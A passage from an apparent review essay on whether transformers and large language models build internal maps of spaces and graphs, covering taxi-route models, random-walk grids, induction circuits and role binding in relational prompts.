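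Finally, they tried to draw the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much better, so occasional random errors do not explain the model's result. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the true map.

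### A good map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90% of the time.

They also showed that the model uses this information. During a ride, they replaced the model's internal signal for the current intersection with the signal for one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model made the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials. The model also represented the links between intersections. When they activated the signal for one intersection and gave the model a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets.

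A separate signal represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. A model therefore needs more than a map of legal moves to reach distant destinations, and a test that scores only legality would miss this failure.

The random-walk model made illegal moves mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. This happened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never occurred in training. These situations made up 5.4% of the test but accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left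 the street network.

The compression score was misleading as well. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the model located both routes correctly in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. It failed later, on the long and unusual continuations. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate with deliberately unhelpful detours from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation, although many rides still failed.

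The same defence does not apply to the shortest-path model, because Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in its activity by the same measure. Vafa's probe had found the current intersection 91% of the time in this model, but that was an average over rides, which can be high if the model does well at busy intersections. The model's activity did contain a signal for the direction of the destination. The model seems to have learned roughly which way to go without learning the streets in between, much as Xia's model did for sites whose routes it had never seen.

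More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary model produced valid routes 85% of the time. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95%, as did one that learned to predict several moves ahead. Some of the fragility in the 2024 study therefore came from the amount and method of training.

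### Grouping places by their legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by testing what a trained model carries over to new tasks. They randomly labelled each true state 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and checked its predictions for the rest. A model that organises its knowledge by state should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different states.

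They applied this to the board game Othello and to random walks along a line of up to five positions. On the five-position line, the transformer always predicted legal moves, but its guesses followed the true positions only weakly. It tended to treat different states alike if they allowed the same next moves. This would group the line's three middle positions together, since a walker can go either way from each.

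Vafa and colleagues took a transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999) and trained it further to predict forces. It learned nonsensical laws of gravity, with a different law for each sample of solar systems.

However, grouping by legal moves does not show that a model lacks a map. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping among the taxi model's intersections, along with signals that distinguished individual intersections. They argue that the grouping is useful, because confusing two intersections with the same exits does not immediately cause an illegal move. In Baumgartner's random-walk model, the middle layers arranged rooms by position, and the last layers then grouped corner, edge and central rooms by their available moves. The follow-up is better evidence of what a model readily learns next than of what it has stored.

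### Working things out before the question

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) tested a three-layer transformer on two tasks based on rodent experiments. One used a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward, loosely modelled on the water maze, and the other used a branching maze with 127 places. For each new environment, the model read a record of an exploratory walk, which listed each place, the move made there, the next place and any reward. It then had to choose the best move from a given place. Its weights did not change during the test, and the places looked different from any in training.

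In the grid, the model did nearly as well as possible after the record showed the reward once. Even when the recorded walk was roundabout, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. The shortcuts often went through places missing from the record. Because the grid always had the same shape, the model only had to work out where each place was and head towards the goal.

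Fang and Rajan argue that the transformer's method was neither model-free nor model-based. In the branching maze, they could read reliable values from the transformer's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, too narrow a range to guide a model-free learner. A model-based learner would need access to the places between itself and the goal when choosing, but the transformer still chose correctly when they blocked that access.

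The model did much of the computation while reading the record of moves. The vectors for the recorded moves, called memory tokens, came to contain more than the moves themselves. In the grid, they included each place's position and its direction from the goal. When choosing a move, the model compared its own position with the goal's and moved in that direction. In the branching maze, it marked the recorded moves that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward. If its current place was on that path, it used the mark to choose a branch. Otherwise, it went back towards the entrance. This simple rule works because only six of the 127 places require choosing a branch.

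The evidence rules out planning at the moment of choice, but not the kind of earlier planning that replay allows. The marks in the branching maze resemble the result of such planning, since they record the way to one reward and would be wrong if that reward moved to another branch.

The positions in the grid would still be right, which makes them more like a map. Their arrangement was also nearly the same when the record contained no reward, so the model had learned the layout without a goal. This resembles latent learning, although the model had already been trained to find rewards in many other grids.

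### Which experience produces a map

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages maps, while training on goals encourages shortcuts that work only in familiar conditions. The taxi models fit this conclusion well. The random-walk model handled detours better than the shortest-path model, but it also had about 39 times as much training data and many more parameters. The type of route probably mattered, because the model trained on altered shortest paths was as large as the random-walk model and had more than a third as much data, yet did no better with detours than the shortest-path model. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games did not.

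Fang and Rajan's model is a counterexample to the simplest version of the rule, because it learned where places were despite training only on choosing the best move towards a goal. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) also found representations of a maze's connections in transformers trained to solve mazes, and changing these representations changed the models' behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' transformers, trained only on shortest paths, arranged the links by distance.

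In these three cases, the model received information about the layout separately from the route it had to produce. The taxi models had no such description, so they could learn the streets only from the routes. Shortest paths are poor data for learning a street layout because they never include what happens after a wrong turn and seldom use some streets. Random walks include many ways of reaching the same corner, so a model that keeps track of its position can use one set of facts to predict all of them.

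Baumgartner's hybrid fits this explanation less easily, because it read random walks and still needed the direction words throughout. But its training scored only the path it wrote, not its predictions of the walk. It also started from a model that already had a working method, and it learned at a tenth of the speed. Training a route model on random walks from the start would show whether the goal or this training history was responsible.

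Training on walks is not strictly necessary either. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on single links of a graph with many separate branches, a larger version of the six-room maze. Although the models had seen no routes, their vectors for places on the same branch became similar. After further training on some branches, a model could name the first step towards the end of a branch it had never seen as a whole. Ordinary training seems to favour this arrangement, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

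A map probably forms when training covers the links well and requires predictions from many different positions and histories. Random walks easily meet both conditions. Goal-directed training can also meet them if the starts, goals and layouts vary enough.

### From walks to ordinary text

Ordinary text has some of the right features for learning a map. A language model learns to predict every word, as the random-walk models learned to predict every step, and people write about places for many reasons besides giving the shortest route. The results from single links also suggest that a model can learn an overall layout from scattered facts, even if no one has described the whole.

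The taxi model's training data contained more than 400,000 moves for each link in Manhattan's street network, but writers describe hardly any street that often. Noroozizadeh's models were trained on every link in the graph, and on large graphs they needed each link in both directions. A text-trained model might therefore learn the positions of a famous city's landmarks well but the connections between its side streets badly.

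Xia and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they started with a model already trained on ordinary text. The model still often failed to recover when they pushed it off its path. As with the taxi models, how well it recovered depended on which routes it had trained on.

Baumgartner's and Fang's models could work out a new layout in context because they had practised on many others. A language model given a maze in a prompt has had far less of this practice, although ordinary text does contain some route puzzles and descriptions of buildings. When Vafa and colleagues gave large models seating puzzles in 2024, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for recognising that two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. This measure may understate what GPT-4 had worked out, as it did for the taxi model, and newer models may do better. But a small transformer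 that builds a map after training on a million grids shows only that the architecture can do so, and researchers have to look inside a text-trained model to find out whether it does the same.

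## How large language models store a structure described in the prompt

Researchers can look for a map inside a large language model while it reads about a place, even if they know little about the model's training. The three main methods each support a different kind of claim.

### Distances, decoding and intervention

Suppose a model reads a long walk round a ring of ten unrelated words, where each step goes to one of a word's two neighbours. Researchers can record the model's vector for each word at some layer and average it over the word's recent appearances. They can then compare the distances between these vectors with the distances round the ring. A common measure is the Dirichlet energy:

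E = Σ A(i, j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if the graph links words i and j and 0 if it doesn't. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours, so it falls as their vectors move closer together. It would also fall if all ten vectors shrank, so researchers often divide it by the sum of squared distances over all pairs. If all the vectors were equally far apart, the 10 linked pairs out of 45 would account for 22% of the total. A smaller share means that neighbours are closer than average. To see the arrangement, researchers plot the words along the two directions in which the vectors differ most, which they find with principal component analysis (PCA).

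Decoding uses probes like those that found room coordinates in small transformers. Neither distances nor probes show whether the model uses the information they reveal, so researchers also need causal interventions. Removing part of the model's activity shows whether that part affects the answer, and replacing it with activity from another prompt can also show what it represents.

### A grid that appears during a random walk

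Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the sequence of words visited on a random walk over the grid. The prompt included no directions and didn't mention a grid. As the walk got longer, a PCA plot of the model's word vectors at layer 26 turned into a recognisable grid. The researchers got similar results with a ring and a honeycomb, and with four other models.

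The new arrangement could override what the words normally mean, at least in later layers. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26. The usual order of the days of the week was harder to override. When Park's group put the days in a new order around a ring, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to predict the next word according to the new ring.

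Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, and they concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. This order would be expected if the grid guided the predictions, but some other process could also have caused both the drop in energy and the rise in accuracy.

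They also ran a small causal test. They changed only the first few components of the vector for the last word in the walk, to match those of another word's vector. If those components encode position, the model should then predict the other word's neighbours.

| Change to the last word's vector | Top prediction valid from the new position, grid | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Random change | 16% | 17% |
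| Two components moved | 57% | 61% |
| Three components moved | 68% | 77% |

The components clearly affect the predictions, though Park and colleagues describe the test as preliminary. The test also doesn't establish what the components encode. Moving a vector partway towards the one for "bird" may simply make the model treat the word as "bird". Any stored information about which words followed "bird" would then produce the right neighbours.

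### Copying earlier pairs

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model needs no map for this task. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier, an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. The circuit uses two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the vector for the word after it. Induction heads then find the words that came after earlier appearances of the current word. In a random walk, every such word is a neighbour of the current word, so the circuit always predicts a valid step.

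To test this, Arditi removed heads from the same Llama model, which normally reached an accuracy of about 0.90 on the grid. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. Removing the previous-token heads also eliminated the grid structure from the model's internal representations, but removing the induction heads did not.

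The second result suggests where the grid comes from. If each word's vector includes some information from the word before it, averaging over a long walk mixes every word's vector with those of its neighbours. In the ring of ten words, if the vectors start out perpendicular with length 1, every pair is at a squared distance of 2. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors puts neighbours at a squared distance of 1, words two steps apart at 2.5, and all other pairs at 3. Neighbouring pairs' share of the total squared distance falls from 22% to 9%, and a PCA plot shows a ring, although each vector contains information only about a word and its immediate neighbours. Arditi did the same with random vectors on the four-by-four grid and got a clear grid.

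A PCA plot in the shape of the graph is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out the overall layout. Park and colleagues had tried to rule out copying by comparing Llama with a model that copies perfectly once it has seen a word. The chance that such a model has seen a given word after l steps, with n words in all, is roughly:

p = 1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

With 16 words, a model that copied perfectly after one sighting would reach 99.8% after 100 steps, whereas in Arditi's reproduction Llama needed about a thousand words to reach 90%. This rules out that kind of copying, but not copying that gets stronger with repetition.

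Arditi's account also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) may help explain the delay. In its theory, attention favours patterns that change gradually from one linked word to the next, and the vectors settle into such a pattern only as the context grows.

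The grid may also contribute to the model's accuracy. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the three directions that held most of the grid, and accuracy fell from about 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the grid directions also lowered accuracy further in a model already missing 32 of the heads. These results fit a middle position, in which the mixing produces the grid and later layers make some use of it.

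Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the model's activity, in separate sets of directions. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. When they inserted the activity from the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk that ended on the same word, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the grid, even for links that had never appeared in the ring walk.

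The transplant is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grid walk that supplied the activity could still have included those links. By the last layers, the activity at the final word may also already contain the predicted next words, so the transplant could have transferred those predictions rather than a map. In the ring condition, the normalised energy rose slightly with context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although by the paper's definition a better representation should have lowered it.

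### Expected visits in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the kind of table that a successor learner stores. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 random walks on a community graph with three clusters of five words. They then analysed the model's activity with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set.

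After about 100 steps, Llama predicted the next word about as well as possible. The best-matching features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (0.62) than with a table of one-step transitions (0.49). Other features correlated at 0.60 with the prediction errors that a successor learner uses to update its table, compared with 0.18 for a signal of how surprising each step was. A probe could also pick out the words that joined one cluster to another, although predicting the next word didn't require identifying them.

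The correlations don't show that Llama learns as a successor learner does. If T is the table of one-step transition probabilities, the successor table is:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

I stands for the current word itself. Arditi added the average of the neighbours' vectors to each word's vector, which amounts to multiplying by I + T. These are the first two terms of the successor table, apart from the discount. So a model that only mixed in preceding words could also look more like a successor learner than a table of transitions.

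The interventions are better evidence because they targeted the error signal. When Demircan and colleagues switched off the single feature that best matched the successor learner's errors, Llama's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. This drop is larger than it looks because each word has about four neighbours and the walk picks one at random, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 25% of the time. The clusters in the next layer also became distorted. But the error signal soon recovered in later layers, so Llama evidently did not depend on one feature to produce it.

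In a simplified two-step task, switching off a similar feature made Llama earn less reward and behave less like a learner that updates values from prediction errors. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not reduce this resemblance. This supports the claim that something like a prediction error affects Llama's choices about rewards. For the graph, the evidence is only that one feature contributes to next-word prediction. The links never changed during the walk, so the experiment could not test whether Llama makes the successor learner's characteristic mistake of using old predictions after a door has moved.

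### A layout that the model barely uses

A model can predict the next word of a walk by copying from earlier in the prompt, so this is a poor test of whether it has a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the layout for anything else. They studied three of Google's Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13B. The words lay on lines or square grids with 16 or 25 places. For each model and layout, the researchers chose the context length at which distances between the model's vectors for the words best matched distances between their places, so that the model's activity already reflected the layout when the test began.

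In the first experiment, the models only had to continue the walk. They reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that the next word followed immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting markers came between the last word and their answer.

Poor encoding does not explain the difference, because the vectors matched the layout about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Extending the context to 1,500 words didn't help. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that researchers can find the information in the model's activity but the model doesn't use it in its answer.

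This is roughly what one would expect if Arditi is right. An induction circuit matches the current word to its earlier appearances. When the current token is a formatting marker, the circuit has no word to match, so the model would have to find the last word of the walk before it could copy anything.

The second experiment required the models to infer a rule, not just produce a valid step. After the walk, they received several pairs of words that followed the rule, such as "two squares down", and had to complete a new pair. They did best on the four-by-four grid, where they scored about 40% whether the rule was a move of one square or two.

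Even a score of 40% may not reflect much use of the grid. For the one-square rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking any word that had been next to the first one in the walk would score 33%. This strategy doesn't work for the two-square rule, but elimination might. That rule divides the 16 words into eight separate pairs, and the prompt shows six of them. When the seventh pair begins, only three words have not yet appeared in the examples, and one of them is the answer. A model that guessed among those three would also score 33% without using the grid.

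Lepori's group checked several other explanations for the failures:

- The models might have been unable to work out the rule. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates explicitly, scores were usually much higher, and some models got more than 75% right on the four-by-four grid.
- They might not have realised that the examples had anything to do with the walk. Showing them three completed tasks first did not help.
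- The walk might have been too short. A longer walk did not help the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

They also found that the vectors for the same words matched the grid less well in the examples after the walk than in the walk itself. Neighbour mixing would explain this too, because in the examples a word no longer comes straight after one of its neighbours.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with written descriptions such as "A is left of B". In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes recovered relative positions best in the middle layers, with an R² of at most 0.37, and much less well towards the end. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the model makes little use of the information. But a model could use the positions in the middle layers and then discard them, because the last layers have to produce an answer.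 The results for Llama 3 8B are also hard to interpret, because the probe worked about as well as it did for Qwen, but Llama answered only 4% of the English questions about relations correctly. That is far below chance for a multiple-choice test, so Llama may have had trouble with the answer format.

### Reasoning models on the same task

A reasoning model could avoid this problem by writing the layout down. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the task with the hidden rules, using walks of 1,500 words or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. Most of these models did clearly better than the smaller ones, and some had reasonable success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Most of these scores are plotted without exact figures.

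The two Gemini models could apply the rules, since they were right almost every time when the prompt gave the coordinates. The researchers then asked them to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks on grids. In separate prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the descriptions, including its own, and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the description put every word in the wrong place. Both models did well on this lenient test, but not perfectly. Telling the models the size of the grid and the general form of the rule improved their scores on the main task, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out the layout.

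Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when limited to 128 tokens of it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without any. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

It is also hard to learn a grid from a walk, because the walk contains no directions and the solver has to work out which words lie in a straight line. The solver can infer this from the links, because two words that are two squares apart in a line share one neighbour, while two diagonally adjacent words share two. But this takes several comparisons, and the study has no human scores to show how hard people would find it.

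### Exchanging activity between prompts

Qin and colleagues used a much smaller structure and stated it outright. A typical prompt says that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol, then asks whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. They used 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of height and age, genes that activate or repress one another, and three spatial relations, such as one place being east of another. They tested 11 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

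To find out how the models stored the relations, the researchers combined vectors from different prompts. They first recorded a model's vectors at every layer as it processed the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, and then as it processed a second prompt with the same structure, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve, held the combined vectors fixed, and asked the model a question.

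If the models store a relation as a fact attached to a name, Eve's vectors should encode that her mother is Daisy. If they store a structure of roles and attach names to the roles, Eve should take Beth's place and become Alice's daughter. The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice. They also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although Eve had replaced Beth only in the first sentence. So the models had connected the two sentences before processing the question, by giving both mentions of Beth the same role.

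When Qin and colleagues asked for the name of Alice's daughter, Gemma-3-27B split its probability between Beth and Eve, as one would expect if both names now filled the middle role. They also tested whether the roles were just positions in the text by adding spaces before the sentences, so that each name was recorded at the other's position. This made little difference to the answers.

Names and roles combine by simple addition:

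a(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role)

The model's activity at a name can be treated as the sum of a part that depends on the name and a part that depends on its role. Suppose one prompt puts Daisy at the top of a family and another puts her at the bottom. Subtracting the first activity from the second cancels the part for her name and leaves the difference between the two roles. When the researchers added this difference to Alice's activity and subtracted it from Carol's, the model behaved as if Alice and Carol had changed places. This worked in most settings but less consistently in comparisons such as height, perhaps because later words held extra copies of the original information.

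### Links joined at question time

The model could store the family as a graph map, keeping the two links, Alice to Beth and Beth to Carol, and joining them only when someone asks about a grandmother. Or it could build a kind of coordinate map by working out each person's place in the family as it reads, much as an animal tracks its position by path integration. The model's activity for Carol would then record that she is two generations below Alice before anyone asks.

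Qin and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with a second prompt, in which Beth is Alice's *mother* and Carol is Beth's daughter, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the model's activity from the end of this prompt, starting with the words "has daughter" in the second sentence, into the original prompt. Carol should become Alice's sister if her activity contained her place in the whole family, but remain Alice's granddaughter if it contained only her link to Beth.

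Across settings, the different models mostly answered as if she were still the granddaughter. They therefore seem to store the links separately and join them when a question requires it. This agrees with Russin's finding that models do worse on distant pairs in an order they have just read about.

There were exceptions, mainly in family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two prompts, only some of Gemma-3-27B's answers matched the family that the transplanted activity came from. The transplant also disrupted its answer about Beth and Carol, whose relation was the same in both prompts. This disruption is hard to explain with links alone but would make sense if the model were comparing positions from two different families. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the activity at the second "daughter" depended on both relations, while the activity at Carol's name depended mostly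 on the latest one. The models therefore store some information about positions alongside the links, but nobody knows why a model uses it for some questions and not others.

### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that uses roles has to get from Beth's name to her role, follow the link to the mother's role, and get from that role to the mother's name. Attention finds stored information by its keys and retrieves its values, so the first step needs keys that contain names, and the last step needs values that contain names.

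Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging the stored keys and values over many prompts with different names, which erased the names but kept the structure. The models still answered well when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but the reverse arrangement ruined their performance. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers could erase the names from about 99% of the keys and values before performance began to decline significantly. The roughly 200 that still held names were spread across many layers. These were sufficient, but at some stages of the erasing the discarded keys and values also worked when tested by themselves.

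The researchers then replaced the few values that lead from the top role to the name Alice with the corresponding values for Daisy, leaving all the keys unchanged. The model still answered Beth when asked who Alice's daughter was, because finding Alice's role depends on the keys. But it answered Daisy when asked who Beth's mother was, because finding the name depends on the replaced values.

No single family tree fits both answers. One damaged entry can produce contradictory answers even when the rest of the structure is intact, which matters for tests that treat consistent mistakes as a sign of a map. The effect also depends on how the question is phrased. With yes-or-no questions, the model can compare roles without retrieving a name, and an edit to the keys made it agree both that Beth's mother was Daisy and that Daisy's daughter was Beth.

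### Whether these findings conflict

Lepori's results suggest that models barely use the structure in their activity, while Qin's show that they use it in detail. Both studies tested the same three sizes of Gemma 3, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. The most obvious difference between the studies is scale, since Qin used three names and Lepori used 16 or 25 places. But scale is probably not the whole explanation, because some of Lepori's models did well with 16 words when the prompt gave the coordinates.

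The form of the description seems to matter more. In Qin's prompts, each link appears once with a label, such as "has daughter" or "is east of", so the model only has to combine two labels. A random walk shows that two words are neighbours but not which direction one lies from the other. A model that stores links and joins them when asked would therefore have the information to answer a question about a grandmother, but it would have to work out the directions before it could answer one about "two squares down". This would also explain how both studies can be right about what they measured. Lepori's group looked for a layout in the distances between vectors, while Qin's group found usable links, which need not produce such a layout.

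The comparison is not completely fair, because a prompt with coordinates gives the model positions that it would otherwise have to infer. A family of three people also provides little evidence about larger structures. With two links, the model gains little by working out positions in advance. With 16 places, joining the links at question time may take more steps than the model has layers for, and coordinates would save a lot of computation. Baumgartner's small random-walk model built coordinates for 16-room grids, but only after training on walks through many such grids.

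A single experiment could address both differences. Researchers could describe a grid of 16 places in scattered sentences such as "the library is east of the museum", ask about places several links apart, and swap activity between prompts as Qin's group did. If answers about distant places changed to match the swapped activity, the model would have computed positions while reading. If the model could answer only about places a few links apart, it would probably be joining links when asked. Researchers could then shorten or extend the same description to find where that stops working.
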